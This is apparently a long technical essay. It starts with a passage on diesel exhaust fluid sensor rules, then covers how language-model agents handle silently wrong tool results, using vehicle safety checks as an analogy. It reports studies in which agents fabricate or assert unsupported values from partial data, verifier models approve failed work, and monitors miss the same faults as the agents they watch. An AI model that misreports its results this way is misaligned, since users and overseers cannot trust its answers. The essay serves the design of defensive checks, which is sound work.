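If the sensors read 400 and 20 parts per million, the conversion is 95%. With diluted fluid, the second reading might rise to 100 and the conversion fall to 75%. This check measures the result that matters for emissions, but it misses some levels of dilution, and a worn catalyst can also lower the conversion. It works only while the system is injecting fluid, which typically requires exhaust above 190°C. Daimler Truck said in Clean Trucking's *DEF sensor delete 'not simple' but a 'common‑sense path forward'* that disconnecting the DEF sensor would set fault codes, and that any alternative would need new software and calibration.

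Changing the confirmation logic may help as much as changing the sensor. The 2025 guidance let a system declare the fluid poor after eight hours of "indeterminate" results. In March 2026, EPA wrote that a system that needs more than an hour for an accurate decision should keep monitoring rather than automatically declare a fault. This is sensible because frozen fluid or bubbles in the tank can prevent a measurement even when nothing is wrong with the fluid.

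The July 2026 proposal goes much further. It would remove the required limit for an empty tank as well as for a broken sensor. EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2026) says this would end sudden speed losses caused by system failures. The California Air Resources Board objects that EPA relied on anecdotes and did not put its analysis of the warranty data in the public record, and says EPA should survey trucking fleets first. The Board agrees that manufacturers need to fix failing sensors, but points out that the same proposal would shorten the warranties that cover them. In July, EPA (2026) said it had received all the manufacturers' data and was still reviewing it.

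EPA did not estimate how much pollution the change would cause. The California Air Resources Board assumed that the share of heavy trucks with tampered systems would rise from 2% to 4.4%, and calculated about 180,000 extra tons of NOx and 1,500 premature deaths in California from 2027 to 2050. Eight environmental groups estimate in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that there would be at least 16,200 premature deaths nationally by mid-century if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid. Both results depend on assumptions about driver behavior.

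Faulty sensors are a good reason for the March guidance, even though EPA has published too little to show how common the failures are. They are a weak reason for the July proposal, because the remedy for false alarms is better detection, and the limits also apply to drivers who really have run out of fluid.

Energy Marketers of America (2026), a federation of fuel sellers, proposes a more precise solution in which sensor, wiring and other unconfirmed faults would trigger only alerts. A delayed, modest limit would remain for a confirmed empty tank, confirmed bad fluid or actual tampering. The federation's members sell the fluid and would lose business without the demand for it, but their proposal deals with the false alarms and keeps a reason to refill. They also found that EPA's alerts would sound less often for bad fluid and tampering than for a low tank, even though a driver who dilutes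 the fluid or disables the system is saving money and has the least reason to stop.

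## How well language models notice wrong tool results

When a tool returns a wrong result without an error message, an agent can only notice by finding something odd in the result. Experiments since 2024 show that language models do this unreliably. In one experiment, agents reacted to nine in ten explicit errors but accepted about four in ten wrong values that looked normal. A second model that watches the agent catches some of these mistakes, but it is a weaker safeguard than it seems because language models tend to make the same errors and the second model usually sees the same wrong data.

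### The broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models with a calculator that returned wrong answers. The researchers generated 300 equations with three whole numbers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and showed each model the equation with the calculator's output. The broken calculator changed one digit of the correct answer, added or removed digits, or reversed the sign. The researchers scored the models' final answers.

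| Model | Correct without a calculator (best prompt) | Correct with a working calculator | Correct with the broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 99% | 23% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 98% | 76% |
| Command-R | 63% | 86% | 16% |
| Command-R+ | 77% | 94% | 57% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90% | 98% | 84% |

Every model did worse with the broken calculator than with no calculator. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it, even for equations they could solve on their own.

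A warning that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, the warning raised its score from 46% to 81%, while GPT-4's score rose only from 86% to 89%. In a separate test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, which was wrong half the time. Without a warning, GPT-4 judged 92% of the outputs correctly and Command-R 62%, not much better than guessing. Warnings also made the smaller models reject many correct outputs.

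The models seemed to respond more to how different the digits looked than to how large the error was. They rejected a wrong answer more often when more of its characters had changed, and much less often when the correct answer was above a million.

Arithmetic makes it easier for a model to notice a wrong tool result, because the model can work out the answer itself and compare. An agent that queries a catalogue for the number of samples meeting two conditions usually has no estimate of its own to check the result against, much as a control unit with a single pedal sensor has no second reading to compare with the first.

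### Explicit errors and silent corruption

Kraishan tested six agents on 24 longer tasks, such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. The tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use. The agents used one ordinary model and one reasoning model from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers.

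Each faulted trial contained exactly one fault, of four possible kinds. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters produced an explicit error. Silent corruption changed a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials, including some without a fault, and analysed 1,694. In the other 226, the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent did not call the affected tool.

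Another language model scored detection by reading the tool call, its result and the agent's next statement. It judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, without being told whether there had been a fault. Its judgments matched a human coder's on 86% of 92 trials. An agent that noticed a fault but wrote nothing about it counted as having missed it.

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of 936 trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of 374 trials with silent corruption. They therefore missed the corruption in 41% of trials. Even the 58.8% is flattering, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded and nothing was wrong. If such remarks are equally common in corrupted trials, the corruption itself led to detection in only about 44% of cases:

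(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 43.7%

Kraishan concludes that agents attend to the error signal more than to the content of the result. Agents noticed the three explicit faults at almost exactly the same rate, even though one calls for trying again, another for finding a different tool and the third for rewriting the call. Timing doesn't explain the gap in how often agents noticed explicit and silent faults, since timeouts and silent corruption typically occurred equally early in a task.

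The conclusion is plausible, but the 41% probably mixes two kinds of missed error. A careful reader would catch a fuel level higher than the tank's capacity. But a share price that is 20% too high may be consistent with everything the agent has seen, in which case reading more carefully would not reveal the error.

Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary model from the same family, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups finished tasks equally well. Kraishan also told the two Claude models to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. This did not improve their detection of silent corruption, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The calculator warning had worked much better, perhaps because the models in that test had only one output to judge and did not have to continue a longer task.

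### Wrong answers built on partial data

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents on 30 multi-step tasks with nine kinds of fault, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs. They built a test environment with real files and databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. To compare the agents' final answers with the truth, they had a model grade each answer as correct, as an honest failure if the agent reported that it had no result, or as a fabrication if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value. Two other models graded a sample of the same runs and agreed with each other on 94%.

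| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. Most of DeepSeek-V4's failures were honest, so a user would prefer them.

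Partial data caused the most fabrication. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Partial data led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system denied permission to read a file. The true effect may be larger, because in about 100 of the 324 partial-data runs the fault never occurred or changed nothing. If none of those runs produced a fabrication, the rate in the rest was about 56%.

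In the revenue example, the agent added up the rows correctly but did not notice that half of them were missing. "Fabrication" is a loose word for this error, because the agent invented nothing. Kaynar and colleagues call it silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and builds its answer on it. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Repeating it would not have repaired the data, because these faults were persistent.

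The researchers kept the task and the affected call the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a refusal. This is better evidence of how the returned content affects fabrication than the comparison between fault types, because the types also differed in the tools and tasks they affected.

Removing the agents' written reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6% overall. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kraishan's result, because Kraishan compared differently trained models, while Kaynar and colleagues stopped the same models from reasoning in writing before they acted. An instruction never to make up a value lowered overall fabrication to 13.7%, but with partial data, fabrication rose from 38% to 40%. An agent that treats partial data as complete has no cue to apply the instruction.

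### What the monitor had that the agent lacked

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, a second model that watched each run and could send the agent corrections. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was stronger than any of the agents. The monitor also had:

- a list of common failure patterns, with advice for each type of fault
- counts of repeated calls and consecutive errors
- a program that looked for the main values in the final answer among the recorded tool outputs
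- a program that recalculated sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent had retrieved

If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once. The programs mattered because models are poor at judging whether an answer is fabricated. An early version of the monitor asked the model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

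The finished monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, fabrication fell by 6.9 points, but correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the stronger model, the programs or the chance to revise, because Kaynar and colleagues did not test a plain second attempt.

The monitor saw only the tool outputs that the agent saw, so it helped little with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs it never acted, because it began supervising only after a visible error. The programs could not catch the $32,000 total either, because it was the correct sum of the rows the tool had returned. E-Gas level 2 has the same weakness when it calculates its torque limit from the same wrong pedal reading as level 1.

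Programs that check tool outputs also miss some faults. The detector in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. But models that review work without such programs can be very lenient. In *TeamBench* (2026), a test of agents with separate roles, verifier models wrongly approved failed work 49.4% of the time when they gave a verdict. Some approved it without looking at the evidence. In many runs the verifier gave no verdict, and including those runs lowers the rate to 22.3%.

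### Do different models make different mistakes?

A monitor from another company may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often failed on the same inputs, and language models show a similar pattern.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set, with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models' errors matched slightly more often if the models came from the same company, and they also matched more often the more accurate the models were. When one model graded another's answers, it overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted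 wrong answers that it would also have given.

These percentages cover only cases where both models are wrong. How often a monitor misses what the agent missed also depends on how often they are wrong on the same item. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another. For each of 1,000 items, the majority view of 100 people counted as correct.

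Each of the nine models was wrong on 28% to 36% of items. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A majority vote scored 72.0%, about the same as the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli calculates that the nine votes carried as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

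Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models amounted to only 2.7 independent votes. Ambiguity therefore seems unlikely to fully explain the models' agreement, although many of the items are ambiguous and the models may have chosen defensible answers that most people rejected. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten open-weight models carried as much information as 3.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a weaker correlation of about 0.2.

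### How often both models miss the same fault

Suppose the agent misses a share p of wrong results and the monitor misses a share q. If their errors were independent, both would miss p × q. With a correlation φ between their errors, the joint miss rate is

p × q + φ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

If two models each miss 41%, as Kraishan's agents did, and their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.41 × 0.41, or 16.8%, of the time. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, that rate rises by 0.39 × 0.41 × 0.59, or 9.4 percentage points, to 26.2%.

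| Each model misses | Both miss if independent | Both miss at φ = 0.2 | Both miss at φ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 16.8% | 21.6% | 26.2% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 7.2% | 10.2% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.21% | 0.40% |

When two models' misses are correlated, multiplying their miss rates underestimates how often both miss the same fault, and the underestimate is proportionally larger for better models. If each model misses 41% of faults, the rate at which both miss is about 1.6 times the product, but if each misses 1%, it is 40 times the product. A designer who multiplies two rates of 1% would expect one undetected fault in 10,000, when the actual number is about 40.

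The correlations come from judging text, so applying them to tool faults is an assumption. For silent tool faults, the true correlation could well be higher, because the agent and the monitor read the same wrong data. Suppose one wrong result in three contains no clue that it is wrong, and each model independently misses 10% of the rest. Each model then misses 40% of all faults, and 34% of faults get past both, compared with 16% if their misses were independent. The correlation is 0.75, even though the models share no weakness in reasoning.

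Adding more monitors would not bring the joint miss rate below one in three. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes this limit with a mathematical model in which the chance of a wrong approval varies between wrong answers instead of being constant for the verifier. In that model, wrong answers that the verifier almost always accepts limit how much repeated checks can achieve.

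### When a different model helps

Some evidence suggests that an agent's own model is a poor choice of monitor and that a different model would be better. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

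*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared newer models that checked agents' work against lists of requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that the models err independently. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, two independent models that each err 28% of the time would overlap by 16%. If each errs only 10% of the time, the expected overlap is about 5%, and 16% would be about three times that.

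Different models may also be more useful for flagging possible errors than for voting on an answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a system that refused to answer whenever any two models disagreed would answer at most 1.6% of all questions wrongly. It would also refuse many questions. In Kohli's panel, all nine models agreed on only 319 of 1,000 items, and 9% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

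Having models work in different ways can make them slightly less likely to make the same error. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal specifications. When both specifications in a pair were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time if they used the same formal language and 21.9% if they used different ones. On a second set of tasks, the rates were 10.1% and 5.7%.

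### When different information helps

Fresh data make a much larger difference. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the results that data-analysis agents received but left the source tables intact. The injected faults included swapped labels, wrong units and omitted filters, the same kind of fault as in the catalogue example. Across 118 tasks and three agent frameworks, the altered results lowered success rates by 26 to 39 percentage points.

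Tao and Yin then compared several ways of giving Claude Haiku 4.5 a second attempt at tasks with altered tool results. A single attempt succeeded on 89% of the tasks. Success rose to 90% when the model was asked to verify its first answer, and to 100% when it started again without seeing that answer. Only the first suitable result in each run was altered, so a new attempt could obtain the correct data. Seeing the first answer may also have biased the model when it had to verify it.

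In a smaller experiment, the researchers controlled what the second look returned. They ran each of 24 tasks twice. With correct data, all 48 new attempts and 47 of 48 reviews gave the right answer. When the second look returned the same kind of false data, none of the attempts or reviews did. The tables were small and the faults artificial, but the sharp contrast suggests that the data available to the second model matter more than telling it to be suspicious.

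*When Tools Lie* (2026) reports similar success for agents solving mathematical problems with a tool that gave a false result. Across its three test settings, agents that checked the result reached the right answer in 126 of 128 trials, compared with 17 of 36 for agents that did not. The fault was again temporary, and in one setting 11 of 55 agents simply repeated the call and received the true value, so they may have recovered without noticing the error.

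If a catalogue ignores a misnamed filter, repeating the call returns the same inflated count. A monitor that takes the filter's name from the same faulty documentation gets that count too, so its result agrees with the agent's.

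## Which vehicle checks carry over to agent tool pipelines

Several vehicle checks can catch a wrong tool result, but they work reliably only if the harness runs them and controls what happens when one fails. Suppose a laboratory's catalogue holds 400 tissue samples. Of these, 240 passed quality control, and 90 of the 240 come from tumours. An agent has to count the tumour samples that passed quality control and order a test kit for each. The catalogue's documentation misspells the tumour filter, so the agent does too. The catalogue ignores the unknown filter and returns 240 without an error.

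These numbers are illustrative, but Dip and colleagues tested agents on very similar questions about a catalogue of 400 records. Much of the evidence on which vehicle check designs work for agents comes from SilentGuard, the set of checks they built into the harness.

### Range and schema checks

A range check on the reply would test whether the total is a whole number between 0 and 400, so the wrong total of 240 would pass. For this check, the harness needs only the reply's format and the size of the catalogue.

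Narrower limits don't help much. Panthi and Abdelfattah's *Outcome Monitors* learns rules from replies recorded while the tools were working. For example, it expects a field to be positive if the field was positive in every recorded reply, with at least three samples. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately faulty tools, the rules flagged 79.6% of silent faults and only 1.39% of correct results. When someone who did not know what kinds of rule the monitor used modelled faults on real incidents, the rules flagged about 46% of them. When Dip and colleagues applied the method to their catalogue, it flagged 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one. A count that is too high can look like a normal count, so rules about normal values can't detect the error.

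Checking the request works much better. Before sending a query, the harness compares each filter name with the catalogue's published list of parameters. The misspelled name is not on the list, so the harness rejects the query and sends the agent the list of allowed names. The agent can then correct its mistake.

Dip and colleagues tested this on nine public research databases after changing one filter name in the documentation. Without a check, seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. The parameter check alone cut that to 21.0% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 70.8%. The full SilentGuard system did no better, with 21.3% wrong and 69.5% correct. The parameter check, which is the simplest, is therefore the best one to start with for a misspelled filter name.

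The parameter check fails when the name is right but the value is wrong. iNaturalist, a database of wildlife observations, ignores a date written in the wrong format and returns the unfiltered count. When the documentation gave the wrong format, every answer was wrong even with the parameter check. Some databases put all their filters into one search string, so checking against a list of parameter names helps little. On the NCBI gene database, agents still gave a wrong count in 57% of runs with SilentGuard.

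A schema, the machine-readable description of a tool's inputs, can also list the values a filter accepts. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent altered requests to commercial services from 27 vendors. One service for finding business contacts returned 28,417 people for the job level "vp" but none for "vice_president". When the researchers wrote a company-size range with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter.

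When the schema contained a rule that a program could check, the altered request produced an error in all 111 cases. When only the written description contained the rule, 44 of 61 requests failed silently. However, 110 of the 111 errors came from the validator of Monid, an intermediary through which the researchers sent their requests, so the contrast mostly confirms that a validator enforces the rules it has been given. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid.

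The test with language models is more informative. One filter accepted 18 department names, but its description gave only one as an example. Twelve models made 88 attempts to use the filter, and every attempt used a name that did not work. When the schema listed the accepted names, none of 89 attempts failed.

Many services provide few rules for checking values. Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in public descriptions of web services and found a machine-checkable rule for only 15.2%. A value can also be valid but wrong. A car-search service described its condition filter as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose "used" all 23 times. The request is valid and the reply is plausible, so a harness cannot detect the error without information about what the user wanted.

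### Message checks: applied filters and data age

For a message check, the catalogue would return the total along with the filters it applied. The harness would then compare those filters with the ones the agent sent. In the example, the reply would list only the quality-control filter, and the harness would reject the total without sending more queries.

The list of filters has to come from the part of the catalogue that runs the search. If the web server copies the request into the reply, both filters appear and the check passes even if the search didn't apply them. Car designers avoid a similar mistake by letting only the sensor-reading task advance a message counter.

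*Outcome Monitors* uses a simple form of this check, learned from recorded examples. If a value in the request matched a field in the reply in every example, a later mismatch triggers a warning. This can catch a tool that returns order 17 when the agent asked for order 71. It cannot catch an ignored filter if the reply contains only a total, as it did in the catalogue that Dip and colleagues used. Their results therefore do not show how well the check would work if the reply listed the filters applied. It would probably work very well, because it would compare the request directly with what the catalogue did, but the catalogue's operator would have to provide the list.

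A timestamp lets the harness calculate the age of the data. The maximum acceptable age depends on the task, since day-old data is good enough for an annual report but not for checking how many seats are free on a flight. A timestamp would not reveal the ignored filter, because the catalogue calculated 240 from current data.

If the agent asks for a list of samples instead of a total, the harness can test each record against the filter. A list of 240 samples would include 150 that do not come from tumours, and the first of these would reveal the fault. The harness can also compare the length of the list with the catalogue's reported total of matches. This comparison matters because 6 of the 14 public databases that Dip and colleagues could test returned fewer records than requested, without an error, when the request exceeded their page limit.

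### Rationality tests: parts that must sum to a total

A database offers better rationality tests than an engine because its numbers have to obey logic. Every sample that passed quality control either comes from a tumour or does not, so

N(passed and tumour) + N(passed and not tumour) = N(passed)

where N is the count the catalogue returns. A working catalogue gives 90 + 150 = 240. With the misspelled filter, the catalogue ignores the tumour condition in both queries on the left and returns 240 each time. Since 240 + 240 is not 240, at least one of the counts is wrong.

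SilentGuard runs this test on every condition in the query, which takes two extra queries per condition. If a database does not support "not", the harness can change the filter's value instead. For example, it can query for normal tissue, and if the answer is again 240, the database has probably ignored the filter. Dip and colleagues tried this on live databases and caught 26 of 28 ignored filter names. For misspelled filter values, the two tests together caught all 15 errors without a false alarm.

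The coolant test needed a threshold of 15°C because healthy engines differ. The sum of the counts can have a threshold of zero, but only if every record is complete and the data don't change between queries. Suppose 20 of the 240 samples have no tissue type on record. A typical database leaves them out of both the tumour count and the non-tumour count, so a working catalogue gives 90 + 130 = 220 and the test raises a false alarm. Another query for missing values would fix this, but SilentGuard does not include one.

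Live databases also change between queries. Li and colleagues saw a total drop from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042 between consecutive calls. Such a change causes a false alarm in the sum test and hides a fault in the value-swap test, where an unchanged count is the sign of a fault. Four wrong answers from iNaturalist passed the value-swap test this way. The harness therefore needs a small tolerance for live data, as it would for a sensor.

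Both tests miss a fault that affects all the queries consistently. Suppose the catalogue also counts samples labelled "tumour-adjacent" as tumours, and 20 of those passed quality control. It then returns 110 tumour samples and 130 others, which still add up to 240.

How well the check works depends on which faults occur. When Dip and colleagues ran the harness without a model on the six fault types in their main test, the full check let no wrong counts through. They then wrote six new fault types and left the check unchanged, and it stopped 79 of the 132 resulting wrong counts (60%). Like diagnostic coverage under ISO 26262, this percentage is hard to interpret without the list of faults tested.

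The tests also work only on suitable operations. Dip and colleagues reviewed 84 documented operations of 13 public services and found that 61 allowed at least one exact test. All 43 searches and lists allowed one, but only 5 of the 16 lookups of a single record did.

### Warning the agent or withholding the count

When a check fails, SilentGuard first sends the query again, much as vehicle software waits for a second bad reading. If the new count fails an exact test too, the harness withholds it, because the failure shows that the database did not answer the query correctly. If the check is a learned rule, the harness gives the agent the count with a warning, because the rule may be wrong.

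SilentGuard estimates the false-alarm rate of a learned rule as 1 / (n + 2), where n is the number of clean examples in which the rule held. It withholds a result only if this estimate is at most 1%, which requires at least 98 such examples. No rule in the experiments had more than 52, so learned rules led only to warnings.

Dip and colleagues compared several reactions using the sum test and seven open-weight models. The table shows results for runs in which the catalogue had a silent fault.

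| Harness's reaction to a failed check | Wrong count | Correct count | No count |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Warn and name other tools to try | 37.2% | 9.8% | 52.9% |
| Warn and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| Accept only checked counts, but leave the failed count visible | 8.8% | 3.0% | 88.2% |
| Withhold the failed count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

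A plain warning did almost nothing to reduce wrong answers, although the agents had clearly read it. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. They gave the number anyway, apparently because they thought they had to give one. Also allowing them to say that the count could not be determined cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%, though the rate ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Without a check, the same permission left 73.3% of answers wrong, because the agents had no reason to doubt the number.

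Leaving the failed count visible caused a different problem. In the example, an agent whose count of 240 has just failed the check might drop the tumour condition and ask how many samples passed quality control. The answer is again 240, which now passes because it is correct for the new question, and the agent reports it as the number of tumour samples. SilentGuard therefore accepts a count only from a query with at least as many conditions as any other query in the run.

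Blocking a result works only if there is evidence against it. The researchers had another model judge the results. When the harness blocked everything this model rejected, 70.8% of the answers were still wrong. When the judge could also see the results of the extra queries, the same blocking left 6.1% wrong. When the judge had this evidence but could only advise the agent, 71.2% were wrong.

OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 models had the same weakness. Without a check, the three versions gave a wrong count in 59.0% to 89.4% of faulted runs. When the harness withheld counts that failed the check, they gave a wrong count in at most 1.4%. Asking the models to run the sum test themselves also reduced wrong answers, to 4.5% on average, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. Outsiders cannot check these results because the logs are on an internal platform of the drug company Genentech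 and the researchers cannot release them.

### What withholding costs

SilentGuard mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. It never repairs a count, and if the database is at fault, the agent can rarely find another way to get the number. It also withholds some correct counts. One fault made the catalogue ignore negated conditions. The agents' questions rarely used negation, so their counts were usually right, but the sum test depends on it and so failed.

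Without a fault, the open-weight models answered 84.9% of tasks correctly with or without SilentGuard. If one task in four has a fault, the researchers' figures imply the following results for 100 tasks:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| SilentGuard | 65 | 2 | 33 |

Losing 3 correct answers to avoid 20 wrong ones is worthwhile for almost any purpose, but the ratio is worse for unfamiliar faults. In the main test, SilentGuard prevented about five wrong counts for every correct one it lost. With the six new fault types, it prevented fewer than two. When tasks with the new faults asked for lists of records, it lost almost two correct lists for each wrong one it prevented. A harness designer therefore has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

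Learned rules add false alarms. On ToolMaze, where SilentGuard had only learned rules, agents completed 52.5% of fault-free tasks, compared with 57.1% when they received only warnings from *Outcome Monitors*. The checks also take time. A faulted run on the catalogue lasted 18.9 seconds on average with SilentGuard and 9.2 seconds without it, though the judge model took 47.2 seconds.

### When a warning is enough

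*Outcome Monitors* only warns the agent, but its warnings also list other tools that could do the same job. On ToolMaze, these warnings raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Without the list, they had no measurable effect, which is consistent with the failure of plain warnings.

ToolMaze suits this approach because many of its tasks have more than one route to the goal. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built it with 270 simulated tools, some of them interchangeable, and made faults either temporary or permanent. Some of the wrong results are visibly absurd, such as a negative number of items in stock. General advice that tools might fail can help with such results. With this advice, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 34% of tasks in which a tool kept returning corrupted results, up from 9%.

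The count of 240 is not absurd, and the example has no second catalogue to consult. After a warning, the agent can only give the suspect number or give none, and most agents give the number. A designer can rely on warnings if the agent has another tool to try and a mistake would do little harm. Otherwise, the harness should withhold the result.

### A second source

The harness can check the 240 against a count from a second source. It could download all 400 records and count the tumour samples itself, or query the laboratory's freezer inventory. If the records used are correct, either method would give 90, and the mismatch with 240 would reveal the fault.

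Comparing two sources catches a mistake only if they don't share it. Querying the same catalogue again is like fitting two pedal sensors to one wire. Dip and colleagues sent every request to the real databases twice, and 89.5% of the answers were wrong, compared with 89.8% for single requests. Repeating calls did help with ToolMaze's temporary faults. Agents that repeated calls completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% with SilentGuard, but they also repeated bookings, payments or messages 2.36 times per run.

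Recalculating a count in a different way from the same database is only a partly independent check. Dip and colleagues tested another version of the harness that recalculated a failed count in other ways and replaced the original. On the faults this method was designed for, 57.3% of answers were correct and 3.0% were wrong. On the six new fault types, the harness returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones. It marked 49 wrong replacements as verified. An engine controller that replaces a bad air flow reading with a calculated one can hide a fault in the same way.

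The best evidence for separate data is Tao and Yin's experiment, in which second attempts succeeded with correct data and failed with the same false data. They did not test a separate database against an ignored filter, so applying their result to this example is an inference.

Downloading the records is practical for 400 samples but not for every database. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned a count of 2,921,148 when it ignored a filter. Downloading that many records would take about 49 minutes at 1,000 records per page and one request a second, so a second source is better suited to checking important numbers than to checking every tool call.

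### A limit on the action

Level 2 of the E-Gas concept would limit what the agent can do with the count rather than look for the error in it. Suppose the laboratory's purchasing records show that it has never needed more than 120 test kits in a month. The harness sets that as the limit and blocks the agent's order for 240, whatever the reason for the order.

The limit has to come from information other than the agent's count. If the harness allows the count plus 10%, the wrong total raises the limit to 264 and the order goes through. The limit also catches only orders that are too large. If the catalogue's reply had been cut short and the agent ordered 50 kits, the order would pass, just as an engine that loses power passes a check for excess torque. The limit also doesn't apply when the agent only answers a question.

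Computer scientists call this separation the Simplex architecture, in which a simple backup controller takes over when a complex one might cause harm. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup can do less than the main controller, but it has to be simple and engineers have to verify that it keeps the system safe. In the example, the backup could block the order and ask a person.

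*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes Simplex as particularly relevant to language models but calls its adaptation an open question, because an agent's failures come from flawed reasoning rather than hardware faults or explicit logic errors. Such failures are hard to predict, but this matters less for a fixed limit, since a cap of 120 kits works whatever the cause. The harder problem is that many agents have no obvious equivalent of torque. For example, it is much harder to define a limit on how misleading an email may be than a limit on the number of kits.

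*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that tests alone cannot show that an agent is safe, because designers cannot list all the ways it might fail in advance. It calls for protection while the agent runs. *ADMITBench* (2026) applies the Simplex separation to advice for industrial plants. A language model proposes an action, and an independent evaluator decides whether the action is admissible and, if not, reports the first test it failed. ADMITBench is a benchmark and does not claim the formal guarantees of a verified safety controller.

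*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a working level 2. The agent writes a plan, and the system formally verifies it against a set of rules before the agent calls any tool. It then enforces the rules while the agent works and uses the plan to guide the agent when an action is blocked. On several benchmarks, agents using this system completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best competing methods and broke none of the rules. But a plan to count the samples and order that many kits satisfies the rules whether the count is 90 or 240, unless one of the rules limits the order.

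Some agent designs use the same language model to choose actions and to check them, so the model can make the same mistake in both. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), one model fills all of the agent's roles, including the verifier that examines each action before the agent carries it out.

Hazard analysis can help designers find suitable limits. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying STPA, the hazard analysis method that the Volpe researchers used for accelerators, to agents. It turns the resulting safety requirements into rules on data flows and the order of tool calls, which a program can enforce. For the laboratory, one rule might forbid the agent to order kits based on a count that has failed a check, such as the sum test, or has not been checked.

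### Feeding the checker known wrong results

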